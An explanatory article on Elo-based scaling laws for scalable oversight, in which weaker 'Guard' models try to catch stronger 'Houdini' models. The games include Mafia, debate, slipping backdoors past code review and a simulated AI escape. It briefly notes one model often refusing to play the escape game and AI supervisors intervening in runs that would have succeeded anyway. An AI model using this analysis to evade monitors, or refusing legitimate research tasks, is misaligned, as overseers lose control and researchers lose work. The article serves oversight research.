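# Elo models of how AI oversight success changes with the capability gap

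## Oversight treated as a game between unequal players

An Elo model of oversight estimates how often a weaker overseer will keep a more capable AI system in check, given the gap in their general ability. Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark of MIT proposed the approach in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. They then gave each model an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each role and worked out how those ratings change with general capability. They used the resulting curves to calculate the chance of successful oversight for a given gap, including gaps wider than any in their experiments.

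### Why the overseer may be the weaker party

Much of the supervision of AI systems consists of a person judging a system's output. A rater picks the better of two answers, or a reviewer reads a proposed change to a program, and the verdict goes back into training or decides whether the work goes ahead. This works only if the reviewer can tell good work from bad. Once a system writes proofs or programs that the reviewer cannot follow, the verdict starts to reflect how convincing the work looks, and a system can conceal a problem just by keeping that reviewer from noticing it.

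Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) observe in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that humans find it harder to evaluate and supervise language models at scale as the models improve, so many people hope other language models can take over the job. Using a model as the overseer does not remove the problem, because if developers do not yet trust their newest and strongest system, the overseer they do trust will usually be an older or smaller one.

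Scalable oversight covers methods for a weaker overseer, human or AI, to supervise a more capable AI system. GreaterWrong's *Scalable oversight*, an index page on a mirror of LessWrong, briefly defines it as techniques that make AI outputs easier for humans to evaluate, or that supply a training signal a system cannot easily game. Engels and colleagues use the term for any process in which weaker AI systems monitor stronger ones, and their experiments include no human overseers. Debate is the best-known proposal under either definition. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors.

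The case for such schemes has mostly rested on arguments about why they should work. For instance, pointing out a flaw may be easier than concealing one, in which case a judge could follow a debate between cleverer parties. Such arguments don't establish how much cleverer the debaters can become before the judge starts to lose. This matters most for nested oversight, in which each model that passes inspection oversees a stronger one. Engels and colleagues describe the existing guarantees for nested oversight as largely qualitative, concerned with plausibility and conceptual design.

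That description fits nested oversight better than it fits the individual methods, some of which researchers had already measured. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested weaker language models as judges of stronger ones. Debate beat direct question answering on tasks where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but results on other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters also made judges modestly more accurate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir et al., 2025) introduced a score for how much a method rewards an agent for telling the truth over deceiving. Both papers compare oversight methods with one another, but neither gives success as a function of the capability gap between overseer and overseen.

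### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

The MIT group says it wants that function because other dangerous technologies are held to numerical safety limits. By its account, the United States requires civilian aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour and nuclear reactors to keep the frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. AI oversight has no comparable limit because nobody can state the failure rate of a given scheme.

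The official documents behind the two figures are less strict than the word "requires" suggests. The aviation figure comes from a Federal Aviation Administration plan, *Aviation Safety* (2023), which sets a goal of no more than 0.94 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The goal counts accidents, not deaths, and covers only general aviation, which excludes the airlines. For commercial carriers, the agency's target is 4.9 fatalities per 100 million persons on board. A later edition lowered the general aviation figure to 0.92, to be reached by September 2025.

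For nuclear power, the group cites the *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001), a staff proposal to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The proposal describes the safety goals as "not limits, but goals", and according to a covering memo, the original 1986 policy statement was not a regulation. The Commission declined to issue the revision for the time being, as recorded in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2001), a memorandum of April 16. The figure of $10^{-4}$ per reactor-year does appear in an earlier NRC staff paper, as a "subsidiary goal" that an advisory committee wanted to make a fundamental one.

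The comparison still holds, because a goal that an agency publishes and checks against data is far more than AI oversight has. By March 2023, the FAA could report a general aviation rate of 0.65 against its ceiling of 0.94. Nuclear power may be the closer parallel, because its risk estimates came before its safety goals. According to the NRC proposal, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was a major step in quantifying accident risk but did not directly address what level of risk was acceptable. The Commission's safety goals followed in 1986, and the proposal treats their numerical objectives as "aiming points" because the methods for estimating risk still had large uncertainties. The Elo approach is at the same stage as the 1975 study, since it offers a way to estimate a failure probability but does not set an acceptable level.

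Aviation and nuclear safety goals are also in different units, as rates per hour or per year of operation, whereas a game gives a probability per attempt. Converting between them requires the frequency of attempts, which cannot be obtained from the game.

### The oversight game

Engels and colleagues call the overseeing player the Guard and the player that tries to defeat oversight Houdini, after the escape artist. In the situations that motivate the work the Guard is the less capable of the two. A single instance of an oversight game consists of five things:

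$$(\mathcal{G},\ \mathcal{C},\ a_H,\ a_G,\ \mathrm{Win}_H)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the game, meaning the rules and the task, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the context of this instance, such as the question under debate or the program that Houdini will alter. Some games draw a new context each time, and others always start from the same position. $a_H$ stands for Houdini's actions and $a_G$ for the Guard's responses. In a single-turn game, Houdini acts on the context alone, and the Guard then responds to the context and to what Houdini did. In a game of several turns, Houdini's later actions can also depend on some of the Guard's responses. The outcome, $\mathrm{Win}_H$, is 1 if Houdini wins and 0 if the Guard does. Throughout this method, "oversight success" means a win for the Guard.

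Two models playing the same game twice may well get different results, because the context can change and because language models choose their words partly at random. The quantity of interest is therefore the probability that Houdini wins, averaged over both kinds of chance, and the natural estimate of it is the share of wins in $n$ independent games:

$$P(H,G \mid \mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Win}_H], \qquad \hat{P}(H,G \mid \mathcal{G}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Win}_H^{(i)}$$

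If Houdini wins 30 games out of 100, its estimated win rate is 0.30 and the Guard's success rate is 0.70, with a standard error of four to five percentage points. The definition doesn't include capability, so the experimenter varies it by keeping the game fixed and using stronger or weaker models as Houdini and the Guard.

Counting wins works well for estimating probabilities of this size, but badly for the much smaller ones in safety goals. To show with 95% confidence that Houdini wins fewer than one game in 10,000, a Guard would have to win about 30,000 games in a row. A worse obstacle is that the pairing people most want to know about includes a system that does not exist yet. Both problems are reasons to use a model that extrapolates from testable pairings to untestable ones.

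The game preserves much of what makes oversight hard because Houdini, unlike a fixed test set of bad outputs, picks its actions in order to win. The format also makes very different tasks comparable, since a vote in a party game and a verdict on a piece of code are both recorded as a 1 or a 0.

The drawback is that to record who won each game, somebody must know which side of the debate was right, or whether the program contains a backdoor (a hidden flaw that a particular input triggers). Experimenters can arrange this by choosing tasks with known answers, but an organization overseeing a system more capable than its staff may never find out that it lost.

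A binary outcome also doesn't record the drawbacks of oversight, such as false alarms. A Guard that suspects everyone is penalized only if the game's rules punish suspicion. Outside the game, false alarms stop useful work, and some tests count them separately. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI supervisors that watch other AI agents and can intervene, the supervisor GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, although the interventions did almost no damage in that environment. The consequences may be more serious when alarms go to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who tires as cases accumulate and starts approving them without looking. Under that assumption, sending every case to the reviewer lets through more danger than sending a well-chosen fraction. The paper is explicit that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and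 nobody has yet fitted the model to real reviewers.

The games also leave out what has to happen after an overseer notices a problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists conditions that include the authority to intervene, the skill and willingness to do so, and an intervention that is available and affordable at the time. The Guard needs none of these, because the rules count a correct verdict as a win. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight an organization achieves, since a company can have the means and still skip the work to save money or time. A Guard's win rate is closer to a measure of capacity than of achieved oversight.

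Elo ratings also leave out how similar two models are, because each rating describes a single model in a single role. Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves, and that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike as capabilities rise. A Guard that shares Houdini's blind spots could do worse than its rating implies.

### From single games to a prediction

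The full method has five steps, each of which uses the output of the one before.

1. Every model plays Guard against every model playing Houdini, many times over, to give a table of win rates.
2. A statistical fit turns the table into two ratings per model, one for its skill as Guard and one for its skill as Houdini.
3. A second fit relates those ratings to each model's general capability, for which the study uses scores from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on the better of two answers.
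4. The fitted lines give the probability that a Guard at one level of general capability beats a Houdini at another.
5. A search over the number of stages finds how best to divide a wide gap when each model that passes oversight goes on to oversee the next.

The group ran the first three steps on a simple counting game, as a check, and on four oversight games: Mafia, debate, detecting backdoors in code, and a simulated escape of an AI system from its developer. Only the first step is direct observation. The later steps each add an assumption about the form of the ratings, the shape of the curve, how far the curve extends, or whether the stages are independent. The study's best-known figures, success rates between 9.4% and 51.7% at a gap of 400 rating points, come from the fifth step.

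### Publication and later work

The researchers released the paper as a preprint in April 2025 and posted a summary on LessWrong on April 30. They revised the preprint in October, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference.

As of October 2026, a brief literature search had found no later study that adopts or re-runs all five steps. The search could have missed one, but there is no well-known replication, and the fitted curves are still based on one group's experiments with models available in early 2025.

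*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes a formal model of a judge who hears two AI consultants. It assumes that accuracy increases with capability and that the judge is less capable than the better consultant, or than both. This resembles the third step of the Elo method, but the paper assumes the function, whereas the MIT group estimated a curve from play. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth et al., 2026) studies a single technique, using lie detectors when training models on preferences. The technique's weak point is that false positives can rise to impractical levels when the data the detector judges differs from the data it was trained on.

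*ReplayRCA* bears more directly on whether general capability is the right variable for predicting oversight success. It scores supervisors by their net effect on the agents they watch and uses no Elo ratings. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with a net gain of 29.1 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, was statistically level with it at 27.5. The other three supervisors were at least six points behind, although only three of the ten pairwise differences were significant. The two leaders also reasoned the longest, writing about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (word fragments) at each checkpoint, against about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest effort setting. With five supervisors, this is only a hint that oversight success may depend on the effort an overseer puts into checking as well as its general ability. The Elo method has no variable for effort.

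## Rating each model twice from its win rates

For each game, the first step of the method produces a table with a row for every Guard and a column for every Houdini. Each cell holds that Guard's win rate against that Houdini, so 14 models give 196 cells. The second step reduces these win rates to 28 ratings, two per model, and the later steps use only the ratings.

### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, designed his system so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* applies the standard chess formula to a Guard with rating $E_G$ and a Houdini with rating $E_H$:

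$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the Guard wins, which is 50% when the ratings are equal. For a Guard 100 points below Houdini, $10^{0.25}$ is about 1.78, so $p$ is 1/2.78, or 36%. A 400-point deficit gives 1/11, or 9.1%, and an 800-point deficit gives 1/101, or just under 1%.

The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. An 80% chance, for example, is odds of 4. Rearranging the formula gives

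$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{E_G-E_H}{400}$$

so the logarithm of the odds is linear in the rating difference. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, and about 120 points double them. In percentages, the effect depends on the starting point. Falling from level to 100 points behind costs a Guard 14 percentage points, while falling from 700 to 800 points behind costs less than one. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are chess conventions, and other values would stretch or shrink the scale without changing any probability.

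### Fitting the ratings

Each model gets two ratings for a game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, because overseeing and evading may call for different skills. These ratings are its domain Elos for that game. A chess player has only one rating because White and Black call for much the same skills.

Chess federations update ratings after players' results come in. The MIT group instead fits all the ratings for an oversight game at once, by minimizing the cross-entropy between the observed win rates $\hat p_{GH}$ and the formula's predictions $p_{GH}$:

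$$L = -\sum_{G,H}\left[\hat p_{GH}\log p_{GH} + (1-\hat p_{GH})\log(1-p_{GH})\right]$$

This loss is large when the formula gives a low probability to an outcome that happened often. If every pair of models played the same number of games, minimizing it is the same as choosing the ratings that make the observed results most likely. The group used L-BFGS-B, a standard algorithm that uses the slope of the loss to reduce it and can keep values within set bounds. The choice of algorithm should matter little because the loss is convex, so any minimum the search finds is the lowest one.

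At the minimum of the loss, each Guard's predicted win rates against all the Houdinis have the same sum as its observed win rates, and the same is true for each Houdini. In a complete table, the Guard with the higher average win rate therefore gets the higher rating. But the fit can still get individual cells wrong, as long as the errors cancel along each row and column.

The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping with 200 random seeds, which means drawing new samples at random from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and refitting each time to see how much the ratings move. The paper doesn't specify whether the bootstrap resampled single games or larger units such as debate questions. In Wargames, the simulated escape, each pair played 50 games, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, or about 49 rating points. A Guard's rating draws on 650 games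 against 13 Houdinis, which would cut the error to about 14 points if the Houdinis' ratings were exact. Bootstrapping captures this kind of noise, but it can't show that the formula is wrong, because every refit uses the same formula.

### The models

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* lists 14 models. The researchers chose them to cover most of the range on Chatbot Arena, their source for general Elo. Elsewhere they give the number as 15 but name the same 14 models.

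| Model | Developer | General Elo | Missing from |
|---|---|---:|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | OpenAI | 1377 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 1356 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Google | 1310 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | 1271 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 1255 | |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 1236 | Wargames |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google | 1220 | |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 1207 | |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google | 1192 | |
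| Qwen2 72B | Alibaba | 1187 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 1176 | |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 1152 | |
| Gemini Pro | Google | 1131 | Debate |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta | 1103 | |

Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play Wargames, and the service that supplied Gemini Pro had dropped it by the time of the debate experiments. Those two games therefore have 13 models each, with 169 win rates and 26 ratings per game.

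Most of the experiments ran between February 20 and April 20, 2025. Developers may have changed some models during that time, particularly ChatGPT-4o-latest, but the group treats each model name as a single fixed player because it doesn't expect such changes to have affected the results much.

### Comparing ratings within and between games

The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every rating in a game would leave every prediction the same. The win rates therefore determine the ratings only up to one added constant. Guards and Houdinis share that constant because each cell of the table depends on the difference between a Guard's rating and a Houdini's, so shifting only the Guards' ratings would change every prediction.

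Guard and Houdini ratings are therefore comparable within one game. If a model has a Mafia rating of 1,200 as Guard and 1,000 as Houdini, it should win 76% of its games as Guard against a copy of itself. If the same model has a Guard rating of 900 in Debate, it isn't necessarily a worse judge than villager, because the Debate scale has its own arbitrary constant. Differences between ratings are comparable across games. A Guard lead of 200 points means a predicted Guard win rate of 76% in every game. Slopes are comparable too, because they are differences in domain Elo divided by differences in general Elo.

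Some games have a natural zero point for ratings. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of agents that play the board game Hex, set perfect play to zero, using a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9. Mafia, Debate, code review and Wargames have no known perfect player whose rating could be set to zero.

### One number per role

Statisticians know the Elo formula as the Bradley–Terry model, in which each player has a strength $s$ and player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. Setting $s = 10^{E/400}$ gives the Elo formula. Because Guards play only against Houdinis, the table resembles the results of an exam, with the Guards as candidates and the Houdinis as questions. The Rasch model, used in educational testing, gives each candidate an ability and each question a difficulty, and the log-odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the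 difficulty. This is the same equation, with the Guard's rating as the ability and the Houdini's rating as the difficulty.

The Rasch model makes a strong assumption, and the Elo fit shares it. If one Guard has three times another's odds of winning against some Houdini, it must have three times the other's odds against every Houdini. For any two Guards and two Houdinis, this means

$$\text{odds}(G_1,H_1)\times\text{odds}(G_2,H_2)=\text{odds}(G_1,H_2)\times\text{odds}(G_2,H_1)$$

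Taking logarithms shows why, since both sides then equal $(E_{G_1}+E_{G_2}-E_{H_1}-E_{H_2})/400$. This property is called additivity, because the effects of the two players on the log-odds simply add up. Two sets of invented win rates show what happens with and without it:

| Pairing | Set A: Guard wins | Set A: Elo fit | Set B: Guard wins | Set B: Elo fit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $G_1$ against $H_1$ | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65% |
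| $G_1$ against $H_2$ | 75% | 75% | 40% | 65% |
| $G_2$ against $H_1$ | 75% | 75% | 40% | 65% |
| $G_2$ against $H_2$ | 50% | 50% | 90% | 65% |

In set A, the odds are 9, 3, 3 and 1. Both products equal 9, and Guard ratings of 382 and 191 with Houdini ratings of 0 and 191 reproduce all four win rates. In set B, one product is 81 and the other is 4/9. Each Guard wins 65% of the time on average, and the Guards' average win rate against each Houdini is also 65%, so the best fit gives both Guards the same rating, 108 points above both Houdinis. This fit predicts that the Guard wins 65% of the time in every pairing, but in two of the four the Houdini wins more often. Results like these could occur if each Guard were good at spotting a different kind of trick.

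### Evidence from other games

Elo can't represent cycles. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* points out that in rock-paper-scissors, the ratings contain no information. A Guard–Houdini table can't contain a three-way cycle, because Guards never play each other. The closest equivalent is set B, where which Guard is better depends on the Houdini it faces.

Elo can also give wrong predictions for a game without cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of transitive three-player games in which player 1 usually beats players 2 and 3, and player 2 usually beats player 3. If player 1 wins 55% of the time against each of the others, and player 2 wins 95% of the time against player 3, then player 2 has the best average win rate and gets the highest rating. The fit therefore gives player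 1 only a 39% chance of beating player 2.

Separating the roles prevents one version of this error in the oversight fit. A Guard that does better than another against every Houdini also has the higher average win rate, so it gets the higher rating. But the predicted probabilities can still be wrong, and the later steps of the method depend on them.

Bertrand and colleagues also measured how Elo's prediction error grows as a game becomes more cyclic. They mixed a perfectly additive game with a cyclic one in different proportions, hid some of the win rates and used Elo to predict them. The error was practically zero with no cyclic component. When the cyclic game supplied a quarter of the log-odds, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, rising to 19 at half and 28 when the game was entirely cyclic.

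The evidence from real games is mixed. Bertrand and colleagues applied their method to a large set of online chess games between strong players and recovered a fully transitive game once they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites violations of transitivity among Go programs and in human chess. These findings are compatible, because a game can be mostly transitive and still contain some cycles. But if transitivity can fail even in chess, there is little reason to assume it in Mafia or Debate.

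### Whether the ratings fit the oversight games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* does not quantify how closely its ratings reproduce its win-rate tables. The $R^2$ values it reports are for the curves it fits to the ratings in the next step. A high $R^2$ there shows that ratings rise smoothly with general capability, but such ratings could still predict individual pairings badly. The paper presents the full win-rate tables as a figure, without printing the numbers.

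The group had enough data to check the formula. A table for 14 models has 196 win rates and only 27 free ratings, since one of the 28 is arbitrary, which leaves 169 degrees of freedom for testing the fit. One test, which Bertrand and colleagues used for other games, is to hide a fifth of the win rates and predict them from the rest. The prediction error, in percentage points, could then be compared with sampling noise.

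The paper's findings on Backdoor Code, the code-review game, give a reason to expect an Elo model to fit it poorly. To win, Houdini has to write a working backdoor and get it past the Guard. More capable Houdinis produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no better at escaping notice. Houdini's win rate is therefore roughly the probability of producing a working backdoor multiplied by the probability that the Guard misses it. The log-odds of such a product generally can't be written as a Houdini term plus a Guard term, as an Elo model assumes.

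The two models may differ little within the range of the data. Suppose two Houdinis produce working backdoors 90% and 30% of the time, and two Guards miss 80% and 40% of them. The best Elo fit is within three percentage points of each of the four resulting win rates. Beyond that range, the models' predictions diverge, because the Guard that misses 40% of working backdoors can never lose more than 40% of its games, but Elo has no such limit. The stronger Houdini wins 36% of its games against this Guard, and Elo predicts that 400 more rating points would raise that to about 85%. That prediction would be too high unless stronger Houdinis also learned to write subtler backdoors.

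Shared blind spots would break additivity too, probably most of all where a model plays against its own copy.

### How the choice of opponents affects the ratings

A model's rating depends on which opponents are in the table if additivity fails, but hardly at all if it holds. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* shows that adding agents that perform similarly to one already present can quickly increase Elo's prediction error.

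Set B shows how this would work in an oversight game. The two Guards start level. If the experimenter adds an exact copy of $H_1$, the first Guard averages 73% and the second 57%, so the fit puts the first 129 points ahead even though neither Guard has changed.

Google and Meta developed 11 of the 14 models in the study, including five versions of Llama. These models may not play alike enough to count as clones. Anyone with the full tables could check by removing one family at a time and refitting the ratings.

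### Win rates near 0 or 1

The log-odds are infinite at a win rate of exactly 0 or 1. The cross-entropy fit doesn't compute them for individual cells, which is why Bertrand and colleagues used the same loss in their experiments. A Guard that beats one Houdini every time usually causes no problem, because its losses to other Houdinis keep its rating finite.

The fit breaks down if a Guard wins every game against every Houdini. Raising its rating always improves the fit, so no finite value is best. The algorithm stops when it reaches a bound or when the improvement falls below a set threshold, so the rating it returns depends on the software settings. A common remedy is to add a small penalty for extreme ratings. The paper mentions neither a penalty nor any bounds.

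Ratings are also unstable near these extremes. If two models play 50 games, going from 25 wins to 26 changes the estimated rating difference by 14 points, but going from 48 to 49 changes it by 124. Pooling a Guard's results over many opponents reduces this effect, unless nearly all of them are lopsided.

Fifty games are too few to reliably distinguish very low failure rates. A Guard that loses one game in 1,000 has a lead of 1,200 points, and one that loses one in 10,000 has a lead of 1,600, but either would very probably win all 50 games.

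## From general capability to skill at the game

The ratings cover only the models that played. Predicting how any other Guard or Houdini would do requires a rule that converts general Elo, a model's score on Chatbot Arena, into domain Elo, its rating at the game. The MIT group assumes that in every game, as general Elo rises, domain Elo stays flat at first, then climbs in a straight line, then goes flat again. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calls this curve the Double ReLU.

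### The Double ReLU

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Subtracting one ReLU from another gives the three-part curve. With $g$ for general Elo and $E_d$ for domain Elo,

$$E_d(g)=E_{d_1}+\alpha\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(g-g_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(g-g_2)\right]$$

The four parameters are the lower level $E_{d_1}$, the slope $\alpha$, and the two values of general Elo, $g_1$ and $g_2$, at which the domain rating starts and stops rising. Below $g_1$ both ReLU terms are zero. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$ only the first term grows, and above $g_2$ both grow at the same rate, so their increases cancel. The upper level is therefore $E_{d_1}+\alpha(g_2-g_1)$. For example, if $E_{d_1}=800$, $\alpha=2$, $g_1=1{,}150$ and $g_2=1{,}350$, a model with a general Elo of 1,100 has a domain rating of 800, a model at 1,250 has 1,000, and every model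 above 1,350 has 1,200. Guards and Houdinis have separate curves, so each game needs eight parameters.

Because Elo points are logarithms of odds, the slope $\alpha$ works as an exponent. Suppose one model is favored 2 to 1 over another on Chatbot Arena. On the climbing part of the curve, its odds against any given opponent in the oversight game are $2^\alpha$ times the other model's. That factor is 2 for a slope of 1 and 8 for a slope of 3. For a slope near zero it is close to 1, so general capability hardly helps.

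The group gives a reason for each phase. Below some minimum of general ability, a player can't play at all, like a toddler who fails to make legal moves in chess. Above that minimum, more general ability makes a player better at the game. The group acknowledges that this relationship may be nonlinear but uses a straight line to keep the analysis simple. Eventually nobody can play any better, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, who always draw.

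The toddler example doesn't quite fit the formula, because a player who never wins has no finite Elo rating. Weak players must win occasionally, by luck or against equally bad opponents, for the lower stretch to be flat at a finite level. Unlike in the tic-tac-toe example, a Guard may also reach the upper plateau long before it plays perfectly in any ordinary sense, because the transcript or program it sees doesn't contain enough evidence to tell a good case from a bad one.

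### Counting to 21

To check the curve, the group used Counting-to-21, a game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says "21" wins. It belongs to the Nim family of games, which mathematicians have solved completely. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then ending later turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. If the first player misses one of these numbers, the second player can take over the sequence.

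The researchers prompted each language model to write a Python program that reads the history of moves and prints the next one, and the programs then played each other. A program that crashed or broke the format lost the game. They computed domain Elo from the results, with separate ratings for going first and second, and plotted it against Arena scores.

All three phases appeared for both players. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, which often failed to produce legal moves, then rose roughly in line with general Elo, then leveled off among models that reliably carried out the winning strategy. On the upper plateau, player 1's ratings were consistently higher than player 2's, as the mathematics of the game requires.

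A few player 1 ratings at the low end of the scale did not fit the curve. The group suggests that the problem may lie in the Chatbot Arena scores, since some of them may reflect how much people like a model's answers more than how intelligent the model is. That could be right, but the experiment has no second measure of general ability to check it against. If researchers attribute poor fits to the leaderboard but still count good fits as evidence for the curve, the curve becomes hard to refute.

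The height of player 1's upper plateau is also doubtful, because a perfect first player never loses and so has no finite best rating.

Language models can produce a Double ReLU in Counting-to-21, but the game makes that shape likely. It has a short, complete solution that a program either contains or lacks, and broken code always loses. The rules therefore create both plateaus, and some kind of rise has to connect them. Lying to a room of villagers or hiding a flaw in a program has no known perfect strategy, so the Counting-to-21 result is weak evidence about whether a plateau would appear in an oversight game, or where.

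### Why the climb might be straight

Better support for the straight section comes from board game studies that relate Elo to the amount of computation that went into a player. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game by playing itself, to train agents on Connect Four and Pentago. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. Elo rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the neural network's size, by about 350 points for every tenfold increase. Among agents whose networks were the best size for their amount of training computation, Elo also rose by about 220 points for every tenfold increase in that computation. The slopes were nearly identical in the two games.

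If this kind of relationship also held for language models, a straight line between general and domain Elo would follow. Let $C$ be the amount of training computation, and suppose that both ratings are linear in its logarithm:

$$E_d=a_d+b_d\log_{10}C,\qquad g=a_g+b_g\log_{10}C$$

Eliminating $C$ gives

$$E_d=\left(a_d-\frac{b_d}{b_g}a_g\right)+\frac{b_d}{b_g}\,g$$

which is a straight line with slope $\alpha=b_d/b_g$. The slope compares how fast more computation improves play with how fast it improves Arena scores. The MIT group doesn't offer this derivation, and nobody has shown that both halves of it hold for the 14 models. The models come from five developers who used different data and training methods, so computation alone is unlikely to order them well.

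The board-game work also supports the plateaus. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them. For each board, he plotted the best rating at each level of computation. The curve was flat near random play, rose by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in computation, and flattened again at perfect play. He fitted it with a straight line clamped between a floor and a ceiling, the same shape as the Double ReLU.

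Jones first tried straight lines, but the flat ends distorted his estimates of the slope. He then tried a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve without the clamped line's sharp corners. Even with thousands of agents and about 700 million matches, the sigmoid and the clamped line fitted equally well, and he preferred the clamped line because its parameters were easier to interpret. The choice makes little difference in the middle of the climb but matters more near the top, where a sigmoid starts to slow well before it levels off.

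Both studies also had an independent standard for checking their upper plateaus. Jones's best agents matched the perfect Hex program. Neumann and Gros compared their agents with solvers and excluded near-perfect agents from the straight-line fit. Without such a standard, a plateau in Mafia or debate could mean perfect play, too little evidence, or a weakness shared by all the tested models.

How far a player's Elo can rise depends on the game. In Jones's fitted curves, random play is about 240 Elo points below perfect play on a 3 × 3 Hex board and about 1,900 points below it on a 9 × 9 board. Nobody knows how large this gap is for an oversight game. If it is similar to the gap on a small Hex board, Elo could plateau soon after it starts to rise.

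The slope also depends on how the players were trained. Neumann and Gros found straight lines early in training too, but with lower slopes. They calculate that Jones's Hex results imply a slope for training computation more than twice their own, and they don't know whether the difference comes from the game or from the networks. They also found that each network's loss, its error on positions labeled by a solver, poorly predicted the scaling of playing strength, even though the loss and the rating describe the same network. A leaderboard score and a Guard rating have much less in common than those two measures do.

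Performance also depends on the effort a player makes during play, which the Elo method has no variable for. AlphaZero agents search ahead before each move, and in Hex a larger search could substantially raise the rating of an unchanged network. Jones found that an agent with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search.

### Choosing a curve from 14 points

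The models in a study may not cover all three phases. The group therefore fits four candidates to each set of ratings: a straight line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau, and the full Double ReLU. It picks the one with the lowest Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), defined as

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2k-2\ln\hat L$$

where $k$ is the number of free parameters and $\hat L$ is the likelihood of the data under the best version of that curve. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so the term $2k$ charges two points for each parameter. An extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to pay for itself.

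AIC is an approximation that works best when the data far outnumber the parameters. For small samples, statisticians usually add a correction of $2k(k+1)/(n-k-1)$, where $n$ is the number of data points. The MIT group used plain AIC. With 14 points the correction adds about 1.1 for two parameters and 4.4 for four, which changes the comparison considerably:

| Curve | Parameters | AIC penalty | Corrected penalty | Cut in squared error needed to beat the line: AIC | Cut needed: corrected |
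|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight line | 2 | 4 | 5.1 | | |
| One plateau | 3 | 6 | 8.4 | 13% | 21% |
| Two plateaus | 4 | 8 | 12.4 | 25% | 41% |

The last two columns assume that the ratings scatter around the curve with normally distributed errors of equal variance. That variance is unknown, so a strict count would include it as one more parameter, which would make the corrections 2.4 for the simplest curve and 7.5 for the most complex. The corrections are slightly larger still in the games with only 13 models.

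If AIC selected a plateau, the corrected version might not. If AIC selected a straight line, the corrected version would too, but mainly because there are too few points to support a more complicated model.

The data also cover a narrow range, so a plateau that includes just the two best models could go undetected. The 14 models run from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, and only three score above 1,300. Suppose Guard ratings rose point for point with general Elo until 1,320 and then stopped rising. The top two models would be the only ones on the plateau, 36 and 57 points below where they would be if the rise had continued. A straight line fitted to all 14 models would have a slope of 0.84 and a typical error of about 12 points per model. That error is smaller than the effect of sampling noise, which alone moves a Guard's rating in Wargames by about 14 points.

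A plateau starting at 1,400 would not show up in the data, because every tested model would still be on the sloped part of the curve. The line and the curve with the plateau would fit equally well, and the line would have the better AIC because it has fewer parameters. The same applies to a lower plateau that ends just below 1,103. Selecting a line means that the extra parameters didn't improve the fit enough to justify including them within the tested range. It doesn't make the curve any more likely to be straight just beyond that range.

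AIC also compares only the curves included as candidates. All four consist of straight pieces, so AIC can't select a sigmoid. The candidates also don't include a flat line, the natural choice for a skill that doesn't depend on general capability. A straight line with a slope close to zero can approximate it, but AIC then penalizes the fit for a slope parameter that may be unnecessary.

### What Chatbot Arena measures

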